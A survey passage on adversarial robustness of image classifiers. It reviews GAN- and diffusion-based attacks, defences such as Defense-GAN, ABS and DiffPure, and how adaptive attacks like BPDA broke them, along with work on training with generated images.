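Dunn and colleagues also tried their method on ImageNet, using a published BigGAN to attack an ordinarily trained ResNet-152. Within 40 training steps, more than 99% of the generated photographs fooled the classifier. Making it return a chosen label was harder, and typically took about 100 steps before more than 10% of the images succeeded. Meanwhile, the Inception Score, which rewards images that a separate classifier recognises confidently and that cover many classes, typically fell from 70 to 12. The experiment shows that the method runs at this scale, but with such a loss of quality and no reported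 human labels for these images, the 99% success rate doesn't establish how many were adversarial examples. Later attacks have searched stronger generators of photographs, such as StyleGAN2 in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) and a diffusion model in *ScoreAdv* (2025).

### Generators that output small changes

Some attack generators keep the perturbation budget and so largely avoid the label problem. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained a network to alter an image slightly so that the target classifier assigns it to a chosen class. They used it on MNIST and ImageNet.

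Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator. Their AdvGAN takes a real digit x and outputs a perturbation G(x), and training lowers

loss for the target label + α · GAN loss + β · max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

The GAN loss is low when the discriminator classifies x + G(x) as a real digit, and the last term penalises perturbations whose norm exceeds c. On MNIST, the attack also kept every pixel change within 0.3. It succeeded 98.3% of the time with all three loss terms and 91.1% without the GAN loss. Once trained, the generator produced 1,000 adversarial digits in less than a hundredth of a second, without access to the classifier.

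On Mądry and colleagues' network, however, AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.93%, an error of 11.1%, compared with 10.4% for PGD with many restarts. Under the budget, a trained generator was much faster than PGD but found hardly any more errors. Tsai's generator, which had no budget, reached 64.2% on the same network. Part of that gap comes from adversarial examples beyond the budget, and part may come from digits that people would no longer give the requested label. Separating the two would require human labels.

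## Do defences built on generative models withstand attack?

A generator can help defend a classifier as well as help an attacker find digits that fool it. Many such defences assume that adversarial perturbations push images off the data manifold, the small part of pixel space that realistic images occupy. A generative model trained on clean images learns roughly where the manifold is, so a defence can use the model to bring an image back to the manifold before classifying it, or to reject an image that lies too far away. Unlike adversarial training, this approach needs no examples of attacks and assumes no particular perturbation norm or budget.

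The digits that Song and colleagues found by searching an AC-GAN already count against the hypothesis, because the generator itself produced them. But those digits were new, and defences built on generative models might still withstand small changes to existing ones, which is what most of their inventors promised.

### Replacing the input with a generated digit

In 2018, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa proposed Defense-GAN, which uses the same method as the robust classifier that Fawzi and colleagues described. Defense-GAN replaces an input x with G(z*), the nearest image that its generator can make, and an ordinary classifier then labels that image. The GAN learned only from clean digits, so G(z*) should keep the shape of the digit and lose the perturbation. No formula gives the latent vector z*, so the defence searches for it by taking 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting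 vectors and keeping the result whose image is closest to x.

The Defense-GAN paper claimed an accuracy of about 96% on attacked MNIST digits. It also tested an attack that differentiated through every step of the defence's search, with no limit on how much the image could change. This attack fooled the strongest version of the defence on fewer than 5% of digits and the weakest on 30%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attributed these low rates to a fault in the attack. An attack without limits should fool any classifier, and if a classifier resists, its gradients are probably masked. They found this kind of gradient masking in seven of the nine defences they examined from a single machine-learning conference, and completely broke all but Defense-GAN.

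They attacked it in two ways. In the first, they assumed that the defence always finds the closest image the generator can make. Such a defence returns any generated image unchanged, so the attacker needs only an on-manifold adversarial example close to x. They found one for every digit with much the same search that Zhang and colleagues later used, which weighs closeness to x against the classifier's loss. The average change had an L2 length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the same kind of classifier with no defence. So even a defence with a perfect search would have increased the length of the change the attacker needed by less than 50%.

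Defense-GAN's real search is imperfect, which protected it from the first attack. Given a generated digit, the search often settles on a slightly different one, which the classifier labels correctly. For their second attack, Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). On the forward pass, the attack runs the defence as normal to obtain G(z*). On the backward pass, it treats the defence as if it had returned x unchanged, so it takes the classifier's gradient at G(z*) and applies it directly to x. This approximation is reasonable because G(z*) resembles x. BPDA lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%.

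The same attack, BPDA, was more effective against PixelDefend, a defence built on the same hypothesis. PixelDefend uses a model that assigns a probability to each pixel given the earlier ones, and changes an image within a small budget to make it more probable. BPDA reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, finished the job on Defense-GAN. Their attack also looks for a generated image near x, but it wants one whose whole neighbourhood fools the classifier, so that it no longer matters exactly where the defence's search ends. It maximises over z the average, over random noise τ, of

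highest wrong logit − correct logit, both computed at G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂

while keeping G(z) within an L2 distance of about 4.0 from x, the limit that Athalye and colleagues had used. Each step averages over 100 draws of noise. Accuracy on the MNIST test set fell to 3% when the defence ran 20,000 search steps from each of 20 starting vectors, the settings in the earlier attack. With its inventors' settings it fell to 5%. The shorter search gives more variable results, so the attack needed larger values of σ.

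A length of 4.0 is large enough that some of the attacked digits may have become other digits, and Jalal and colleagues did not ask people to check. Such digits are unlikely to explain most of the fall, since changes about half as long defeated a perfect search.

### Pairs of latent vectors

The attack on Defense-GAN is a restricted version of a more general search that Jalal and colleagues call the overpowered attack. It needs no real image. It looks for two latent vectors whose images are close together but receive different answers:

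maximise over z and z′ the difference between f(G(z)) and f(G(z′)), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε

Here η is the largest distance allowed between an input and its generated replacement. The limit follows from the triangle inequality. If a clean image and its attacked version are ε apart, and each lies within η of its replacement, the two replacements are at most 2η + ε apart. If the classifier gives the same answer to both images in every pair this close, no attack within ε can change the answer of a defence that replaces its inputs. The attack is "overpowered" because the attacker also chooses where the defence's search ends, which a real attacker can't do. On photographs of faces, 57% of the valid pairs changed the classifier's answer, but none changed the answer of the full defence, again because its search was inexact.

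Jalal and colleagues also used the pairs for adversarial training. They started with an MNIST network trained on PGD examples with an L2 budget of 1.5. They found 50 pairs on which the network's outputs differed, took one small training step to make those outputs more similar, and returned to PGD training for five passes through the data. They repeated this about ten times. The generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that learns to compress images into latent vectors and reconstruct them.

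| Training | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 1.5 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| TRADES | 91.9% | 69.6% |
| PGD and latent pairs | 96.3% | 95.2% |

The attack here was PGD with 40 steps on real test digits, and using 100 steps made almost no difference. PGD training had reached 100% robust accuracy on the training digits but stalled at about 90% on the test digits. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs helped by moving the network to a point from which further training could improve it.

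The network in the last row needs to be tested with an attack that does not use gradients. Raising the budget from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered the other two networks' accuracy by 14 and 22 points but this one's by only 1, and Athalye and colleagues list attack success that does not grow with the budget as a sign of gradient masking. PGD has also greatly overstated L2 robustness on MNIST before. On Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained against L∞ changes, a PGD-type attack with an L2 budget of 1.5 left accuracy at 88%, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted classes, left it at 37%.

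### Which class could have produced this image?

The comparison with the Boundary Attack comes from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* by Schott, Rauber and colleagues, who also explain why replacing the input fails. Many adversarial examples look like normal images, so the generator has nothing to remove, and the classifier behind it is as vulnerable as before. Their own model does not use that classifier.

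Their analysis-by-synthesis (ABS) model contains ten VAEs, each trained on one digit. To classify an image, it asks which of them can reproduce it best. It tries 8,000 random latent vectors per class, takes 50 gradient steps from the best one, and computes

score of class c = − ‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − penalty(z)

where G_c(z) is the image that the class's decoder makes from z, σ sets the weight of the distance, and the penalty grows as z becomes less typical. The class with the highest score wins. The encoders, which turn images into latent vectors, play no part at this stage, because an attacker could fool them like any other network.

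This design allows a simple bound. Suppose the closest 7 that the model can make lies at distance d₇ from the image, and the closest 1 at distance d₁. An attacker's change of length ε can add at most ε to the first distance and take at most ε off the second. Leaving the penalty aside, the answer cannot switch from 7 to 1 unless

ε ≥ (d₁ − d₇) / 2

With the penalty included, the bound averaged 0.69 over the MNIST test digits, compared with 0.48 for an earlier guarantee from adversarial training. The bound is slightly weaker than a certificate because it assumes that the search finds the closest image of every wrong class. Schott and colleagues argue that this assumption nearly always holds in a smooth latent space with so many starting points.

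For each image, the reported result is from the most successful attack in a large collection. In the table, "binary ABS" is a version of ABS that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1.

| Model | Clean accuracy | L2, ε = 1.5 | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L0, ε = 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
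| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The ABS model's scores depend on Euclidean distance, which explains its weakness in the L∞ column. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a perturbation of L2 length 8.4, far more than the L2 column allows. Rounding removes most of these changes, as it does for ordinary networks. But it also lets L2 attacks succeed with smaller perturbations, because raising a background pixel only halfway, to 0.5, has the effect of full ink. No version is best in every column. The adversarially trained network has the most uneven results, falling to 0% when an attacker may change 12 pixels by any amount.

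An ABS model finds its answer by a search, so it has no convenient gradient. Schott and colleagues instead estimated gradients numerically, used adversarial examples made for other networks, ran the Boundary Attack, and designed an attack specifically for this model. Their Latent Descent attack moves the image in small steps towards the best reproduction from a wrong class. No single attack lowered the ABS model's L2 accuracy below 83%, and taking the best attack for each image gave the 80% in the table. They concede that the missing gradients may have given their model an unfair advantage. The median L2 change that fooled it was 2.3, well above the average bound of 0.69, so a better attack could lower these figures.

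### Inverting a conditional GAN

Ten separate models are manageable for digits but not for a thousand classes. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, used a single conditional GAN instead. For each class c, they search for the latent vector that minimises

‖G(z, c) − x‖₂ − β · log P(z)

and return the class with the lowest result. The second term favours latent vectors that were likely in training. Without it, accuracy on clean digits fell from 97.5% to 86.7%, presumably because an unusual latent vector can make a digit of one class resemble another. With 10 starting vectors and 200 steps per class, classifying one digit takes 20,000 gradient steps.

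Alirezaei and Tasdizen argue that their method does not mask gradients, because the input x appears in the score itself, so the score changes with x even when the generated image does not. In Defense-GAN, by contrast, the classifier receives only G(z*), the generated image closest to x. Many inputs have the same closest generated image, so a small change to x often leaves G(z*) unchanged and the gradient is close to zero.

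Danskin's theorem, which is also used to justify PGD training, supports this reasoning. If the search has found the true minimum, the attacker can hold z fixed and differentiate only with respect to x. The resulting gradient points from the generated image to x. An attacker therefore moves the image away from its closest match in the correct class and towards its closest match in a wrong one.

| White-box attack, ε = 0.3 | MNIST, inversion | MNIST, adversarial training | Fashion-MNIST, inversion | Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training |
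|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.4% | 94.9% | 41.8% | 73.9% |
| PGD | 85.8% | 92.0% | 36.9% | 71.7% |

These results pass two of Athalye and colleagues' checks. PGD lowers accuracy more than single-step FGSM does, whereas Defense-GAN fails this check in the figures that Alirezaei and Tasdizen quote, with 98.1% accuracy under FGSM and 98.9% under PGD. White-box attacks also lower accuracy more than the black-box attack, in which PGD examples made on a substitute network left accuracy at 95.8%.

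The evidence is still incomplete, because the real search starts at random and may stop short of the minimum. The score can then jump from one run to the next, and a gradient from a single run may mislead the attacker. Jalal and colleagues had dealt with the same problem in Defense-GAN by averaging over noise, but Alirezaei and Tasdizen report no averaging. They also compare their 85.8% with Defense-GAN's 55% under BPDA, but the BPDA attack had an L2 limit of about 4.0, so the two figures are not comparable. Even by the reported figures, inversion was less robust than adversarial training on both datasets, and on clothing it lost more than half of its clean accuracy of 84.5%.

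### Detecting a mismatch with an AC-GAN

A defender can also leave the classifier alone and refuse suspicious images. Suppose an attack makes a classifier read a 6 as a 7. The image still looks like a 6, so it should be a poor example of a 7. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, test this with an AC-GAN trained on clean images. Given the image and the classifier's answer, they compute three quantities:

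- D(x), the discriminator's probability that the image is real
- p(7 | x), the auxiliary classifier's probability for the predicted class
- the squared distance from the image to the closest 7 that the generator can make

Their best detector on photographs adds the logarithms of the first two and raises an alarm when the sum is too low. They measured detectors by the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, counting only false-alarm rates up to 20%, so a perfect detector scores 0.2 and random guessing scores 0.02.

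On MNIST this detector scored between 0.186 and 0.197, depending on the attack. A GAN-based detector that ignored the predicted class scored at most 0.100, so using the predicted class makes a large difference. A much simpler method, which estimates how densely the classifier's internal features are packed around each class, scored about 0.189, so the AC-GAN added little on digits. It had a clear advantage on CIFAR-10, scoring at least 0.182 while the simpler method scored between 0.053 and 0.164. The generator's distance was useless there, scoring between 0.018 and 0.025, because the generator could not reproduce even clean photographs.

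The detector can also suggest a corrected label. For the attacked digits it detected, the auxiliary classifier gave the right class about 89% of the time, compared with 92% for Defense-GAN. On CIFAR-10, the auxiliary classifier was right about 82% of the time and Defense-GAN only 21%. Defense-GAN depends on reproducing the input, so it is limited by the quality of its generator.

These scores are all for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. Wang, Miller and Kesidis tested an attacker who knew both, but only on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and only against the version that uses the discriminator. The attack optimised one loss for the classifier and the detector together. With no limit on the change, it fooled both on every image, as it could with any defence, but this took a larger change than fooling the classifier alone. They ran no such test on MNIST, and they warn that some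 detectors that work on MNIST fail on CIFAR-10.

A recent detector has had less testing of this kind. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) trains a GAN's discriminator to classify images as clean or as one of five types of attack. The system then alters the image in ten harmless ways, such as flipping or blurring it, and measures how much the classifier's answers and internal features vary. A final network turns these measurements into a verdict and an estimate of its own uncertainty. On small ImageNet pictures, the full system ranked a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one 92.1% of the time. Without the discriminator, the figure was 87.5%.

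Boughdiri and colleagues describe an attacker with full access to the target model, but in their experiments the attacks are aimed at the classifier. They tried standard attacks, attacks made on other networks, and a combination of PGD with rotation and scaling that was not used to train the detector. This combination lowered the figure to 86.5%. They report no attack optimised against the detector and name adaptive attacks as a remaining risk. Their results therefore correspond to the unaware attacker in Wang, Miller and Kesidis's study.

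### Purifying photographs with diffusion models

Later defences of the Defense-GAN type replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images in small steps and reproduces photographs far better. DiffPure, introduced in 2022, first mixes the input with random noise:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

The value of a sets the noise high enough to mask a perturbation but low enough to keep the object recognisable. The diffusion model then removes the noise over dozens of steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

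This gives an attacker two difficulties. Each run draws new noise, so the gradient varies and the attacker has to average it over many runs. The exact gradient also depends on every denoising step, and keeping all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Attackers usually store only the image after each step and recompute the rest when needed. *ADBM* (2024) combined averaging with exact gradients and measured a robust accuracy of 45.83% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

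Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in existing programs for computing these gradients. Some called the denoising network at slightly wrong times because of rounding, some averaged over too few runs, and some left out part of the path through which the input affects the result. Correcting the errors lowered one published figure for DiffPure from 62.11% to 48.05%, with the scoring otherwise unchanged.

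Scoring a random defence is a separate problem. Early studies purified the final attacked image once and checked the label. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected in *DiffHammer* that an attacker may submit the same image repeatedly. If each purification has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only 35%. Kassis and colleagues therefore report two figures. For the worst-case figure, the attacker succeeds if any of ten purifications fails. For the majority-vote figure, the defender classifies ten purified copies and returns the most common label. The table gives their results on 256 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255. GDMP is a purifier that also uses the input to guide denoising.

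| Purifier and attack | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, no attack | 89.1% | 91.0% |
| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| DiffPure, exact gradients | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP, no attack | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| GDMP, exact gradients | 7.0% | 16.8% |

BPDA had broken PixelDefend, but DiffPure would have seemed fairly robust if tested with BPDA under a majority vote. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, but a diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean images. The same study found that, contrary to the manifold hypothesis, purifiers seldom restore the original image and more often smooth the perturbation into a consistent pattern.

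Kassis and colleagues reject the hypothesis more directly. They prove that, because the denoiser is a neural network, an attack with exact gradients in effect optimises the whole denoising process, so that the purified images are adversarial too. They therefore also disagree with *DiffHammer*, which argues that averaging over all runs gives misleading gradients and that an attack should concentrate on the vulnerable runs. With corrected gradients, this selective attack did no better than the ordinary one against DiffPure. It did clearly worse against GDMP under a majority vote, leaving accuracy at 25.4% instead of 16.8%.

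The error in the gradient path mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its originally reported robust accuracy was about 92%. Once the attack could differentiate through the guidance, accuracy fell to 2.7–4.3% in the worst case and 25.8–27.7% under a majority vote, even with 128 purified copies.

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack without a norm limit. It passes the image through filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours and adjusts the blend at every point, so the changes are smooth and noise does not easily mask them. The attack uses LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, to keep the result close to the original. Under a majority vote, DiffPure kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the attack is limited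 by LPIPS instead of a norm. Adversarial training had not prepared the classifier for such changes and did not help either, with accuracy at 0.78%.

These tests require a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a PGD attack with averaging on 64 photographs took two days on two data-centre graphics cards, against a purifier weakened to nine denoising steps. Worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1%. Researchers may be tempted to save computation by using fewer attack steps and less averaging, but both make a defence look better. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies randomness and the computation needed for full gradients as the main obstacles to a reliable estimate, and notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness.

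New purifiers continue to appear. *TARO* (2026) repeated the smooth attack on two standard diffusion purifiers, reducing the accuracy of both to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, and reports that its own method remained substantially more robust. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) evaluates its purifier with full gradients and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, to allow comparison with adversarial training. It also cites evidence that PGD with averaging is a stronger test of diffusion defences, so its reported robust accuracy is probably an overestimate. The figures for both new defences come from their inventors, as did the first figures for Defense-GAN and MimicDiffusion.

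Diffusion models have also revived classification by synthesis. A diffusion classifier picks the class label that most helps the model remove noise from the image, much as the ABS model picks the class whose VAE best reproduces the digit. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) cites work from 2024 as evidence that such classifiers resist attack. Like purifiers, they use random noise and run a large network repeatedly, so measurements of their robust accuracy are open to the same two errors. A less compute-intensive approach trains a small classifier on a diffusion model's internal features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) found that this takes little computation and gives some robustness, but not as much as adversarial training. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models*, the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking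 of robust classifiers, all rely on adversarial training.

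## Does training on generated images make a classifier more robust?

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, which is one reason it works less well on photographs than on digits. A generator can help by supplying extra labelled images, or by acting as the attacker and learning to produce harmful changes to real images. Extra images from diffusion models have raised robust accuracy on small photographs considerably. GANs have helped less, and there is little evidence that a learned attacker improves on PGD.

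### Why robust learning needs more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD. On MNIST, robust accuracy was about 90% on the test digits and only a little higher on the training digits. Under PGD attack, the CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled nearly all its training photographs but only 47% of the test photographs. Without an attack, it correctly labelled about 87% of the test photographs.

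To find out whether a better algorithm could close this gap, they analysed an artificial task with two classes. In their Gaussian model, an image with label y, which is +1 or −1, is

x = y · θ + σ · noise

Here θ is an unknown pattern of d numbers with a typical size of 1, and the noise at each pixel is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one training example is enough to reach an ordinary error of 1%. The classifier multiplies that example by its label, uses the result as its weights, and predicts the label of a new image from the sign of the weighted sum of its pixels.

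Suppose d = 150,528, the size of a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 12. One training example gives almost no information about any single pixel, but combining all the pixels brings the error down to about 0.4%. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.25, the score falls by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, as with any linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise and have an average size of 9.6, so the attack subtracts 2.4 per pixel. The correct class leads by only 1 per pixel, so the attack nearly always succeeds. Averaging 12 examples cancels much of the noise. The average size of the weights falls to 2.9, the attack subtracts 0.72 per pixel, and the robust error is about 0.6%.

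This averaging method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, for ε up to ¼. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error of any classifier is close to 50%, the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

Their proof needs only one perturbation per class. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is some vector z. If no entry of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from every image of the first class and add it to every image of the second. The two classes then have the same distribution to anyone who knows only those n examples. The same perturbation works against every classifier trained on those examples, so attacks also transfer between classifiers in this model.

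MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model with binary pixels. Each pixel is −1 or +1 and matches its class's pattern with a probability slightly above one half. As in the first model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more to be robust. However, rounding each pixel to −1 or +1 before classification removes any change smaller than 1 (0.5 on MNIST's scale), so one example is then enough for robust accuracy too.

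They tested this on real digits by replacing the first convolutional layer with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). The first ignores pixels below ε, and the second responds only to pixels above 1 − ε. With this layer, ordinary training came close to the best published robustness at ε = 0.1, and networks needed far fewer digits to become robust. The same idea made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

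MNIST leaves little room for extra data to improve robustness under an L∞ budget. There is more room under an L2 budget, where rounding gives less protection and Jalal and colleagues' PGD-trained network was less robust on test digits than on training digits.

### A generator as the opponent

A generator can produce a perturbation in a single pass instead of PGD's many steps, so several researchers have trained one alongside the classifier, in a game much like that of a GAN:

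min over f, max over G of E[loss(f(x), y)] + E[loss(f(x + ε · G(x)), y)]

The classifier f learns to label both clean and altered images correctly, while the generator G learns to make the altered ones harder to classify.

Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2023), in *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with four generator inputs: the image, the image with random noise, the sign of the classifier's gradient, and the gradient sign with the image. Classifiers became more robust when the generator received the gradient sign, which already gives the direction of an FGSM attack. Their accuracy was about 45% against FGSM and PGD with up to 100 steps, at a budget of 8/255. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had measured 45.8% after PGD training. The networks differ, but the comparison gives no sign that the generator is a stronger training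 opponent than PGD.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, October 2025) applies a version of the idea to MNIST. It argues that a defender should train against a probability distribution of attacks because the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. Adversarial training is the limiting case in which the distribution contains only the worst attack and training finds a single set of weights. The paper's classifier is a small convolutional network in which every weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value.

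One of their distributions comes from a generator that takes a real digit and its label:

1. Two convolutional layers with 16 filters each process the digit, and a third reduces the result to the size of the original image.
2. Another layer turns the label into a list of the same length, and the generator adds the two.
3. The output is an average change and a standard deviation for each pixel.
4. The training program draws a random perturbation from these values and adds it to the digit.

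For each batch, the program updates the generator to raise the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on new samples from the generator. Like a conditional GAN's generator, this one takes a label and random noise, but it alters existing digits instead of creating new ones, and no discriminator checks the result.

The table gives accuracy on MNIST with an L2 budget of 2.

| Training images | Clean | PGD, 1 step | PGD, 50 steps |
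|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of random noise and three one-step attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Half clean, half learned attacks | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Learned attacks only | 59% | 54% | 47% |

Arce and colleagues treat the second row as standard adversarial training and emphasise how far training on learned attacks outperforms it. But that baseline trains only on one-step attacks, and networks trained that way often remain vulnerable to PGD. A fairer comparison is with the PGD-trained network that Jalal and colleagues tested, which kept 76.1% accuracy at a larger L2 budget of 2.5, although its architecture was different. Even within the table, training with a single gradient step and added noise gave better results against 50-step PGD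 than training with the learned generator. The strongest attack in the study was 50-step PGD, and the study did not use AutoAttack, which includes an attack that works without gradients.

*Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes ATGAN, a defense in which a generator takes an attacked image and returns a cleaned one. An AC-GAN-style discriminator then classifies the result and judges whether it is a real clean image. ATGAN is unrelated to AT-GAN, an attack that retrains a generator. The earlier Defense-GAN trained its generator only on clean digits, whereas ATGAN uses PGD throughout training to attack the generator and classifier as one network, so both learn from attacks that pass through the cleaning step.

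The MNIST results below are for networks trained at ε = 0.3 in the L∞ norm.

| Test budget | Ordinary network with PGD training | ATGAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 85.7% | 98.3% |
| 0.30 | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.45 | 5.0% | 95.2% |

The paper presents this as evidence that ATGAN holds up better when the test budget differs from the training budget. But true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 0.15 is also allowed at 0.30. PGD must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 14% of the digits when it attacked the ordinary network at 0.30. The stated step size for MNIST, which is 1, may explain this. It is more than three times the budget, so each step moves nearly every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, skipping smaller changes. A network trained on such images could learn to handle little besides these extreme changes.

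ATGAN passed two checks for gradient masking. PGD with 1,000 steps left its accuracy at 97.0%, and PGD with no limit on the perturbation size reduced it to 0.5%. Neither check rules out adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and the tests did not include AutoAttack. At the matched budget, ATGAN scored lower than the ordinary network.

### Generated images as extra training data

If the main obstacle is a shortage of examples, a generator is more directly useful as a source of labelled images. *Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) combines this use with adversarial training. An AC-GAN's discriminator receives real images perturbed by PGD, along with new images from the generator. In a final stage, the discriminator's classifier trains on attacked versions of both real and generated images. PGD, not the generator, produces the attacks throughout.

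On CIFAR-10, Rob-GAN raised robust accuracy from 53.74% to 57.43% against L∞ perturbations of up to 0.04 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. On small images from 143 ImageNet classes, it raised robust accuracy from 8.32% to 13.7% against perturbations of up to 0.03. Accuracy on clean images from those classes also rose, from 20.05% to 32.4%, so part of the gain came from a better classifier rather than greater resistance to attack. Liu and Hsieh tested only with PGD and did not use MNIST.

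A classifier that resists attacks on generated images may still fail on real ones. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training and testing wholly on generated digits. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a limit on how much robustness can be lost between generated and real data. They define the average robustness of a classifier f as the average distance from an image to the nearest image that f does not give the correct label. If the classes are equally common in both distributions, then

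| Rob(f, real) − Rob(f, generated) | ≤ W

W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average distance that any pairing of generated and real images within a class can achieve, averaged over the classes.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose a real 7, x, is paired with a generated 7, g, and the nearest misclassified image to g is x′. Since x and g have the same label, x′ also counts as an error for x. The distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to g plus the distance from g to x′. Averaging over all pairs shows that the classifier's average robustness is at most W higher on real images than on generated ones, and swapping x and g gives the other half of the inequality. If W is 0.5 and a classifier's average robustness is 2.0 on generated digits, it is between 1.5 and 2.5 on real ones.

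The theorem explains when sampling more images stops helping. A classifier trained on a finite set of generated images is usually less robust on new images from the same generator than on its training images. More samples can reduce this gap but not W, which depends only on the generator. The theorem is limited in practice because it concerns average distance instead of robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, and because W is hard to estimate from samples of real images.

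### From GANs to diffusion models

Sehwag and colleagues compared seven generative models trained on CIFAR-10. They drew a million images from each model, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each set alone, and tested it on real photographs. In the table, DDPM is a diffusion model and the other six are GANs. FID is a common measure of image quality that compares the features of generated and real images. Lower is better.

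| Training images | Robust accuracy on real photographs | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real photographs | 48.7% | | |
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

A classifier trained on a million diffusion images was more robust than one trained on the 50,000 real photographs. Classifiers trained on GAN images were all less robust than the one trained on photographs. FID would have been a poor way to choose a generator, since it ranks StyleGAN first and DiffBigGAN, the worst source of training images, fourth.

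The last column is ARC, Sehwag and colleagues' own measure of how far generated images are from real ones. An ordinary discriminator can't measure this distance because it recognises almost any generated image. A ResNet-18 told DDPM images from real ones 98.3% of the time and StyleGAN images 99.9% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues therefore trained a discriminator to withstand an attacker who can change every image by up to ε to disguise where it came from. As ε grows, the discriminator's accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls at smaller ε when the real and generated distributions are close. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line.

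Ranking all seven models by ARC gave the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy. W is also provably at least four times the ideal ARC, which is the value for the best possible discriminator. A large ideal ARC therefore shows that a generator is far from the real data, but a small one doesn't prove that the generator is close.

In practice there is no reason to leave out the real images. In the main experiments, each training batch was half real images and half generated ones, which doubled the training time. The results below are robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

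| Dataset and L∞ budget | No generated images | GAN images added | Diffusion images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.1% | 52.5% | 60.6% |
| CelebA, 8/255 | 60.2% | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 2/255 | 28.1% | 28.2% | 28.4% |

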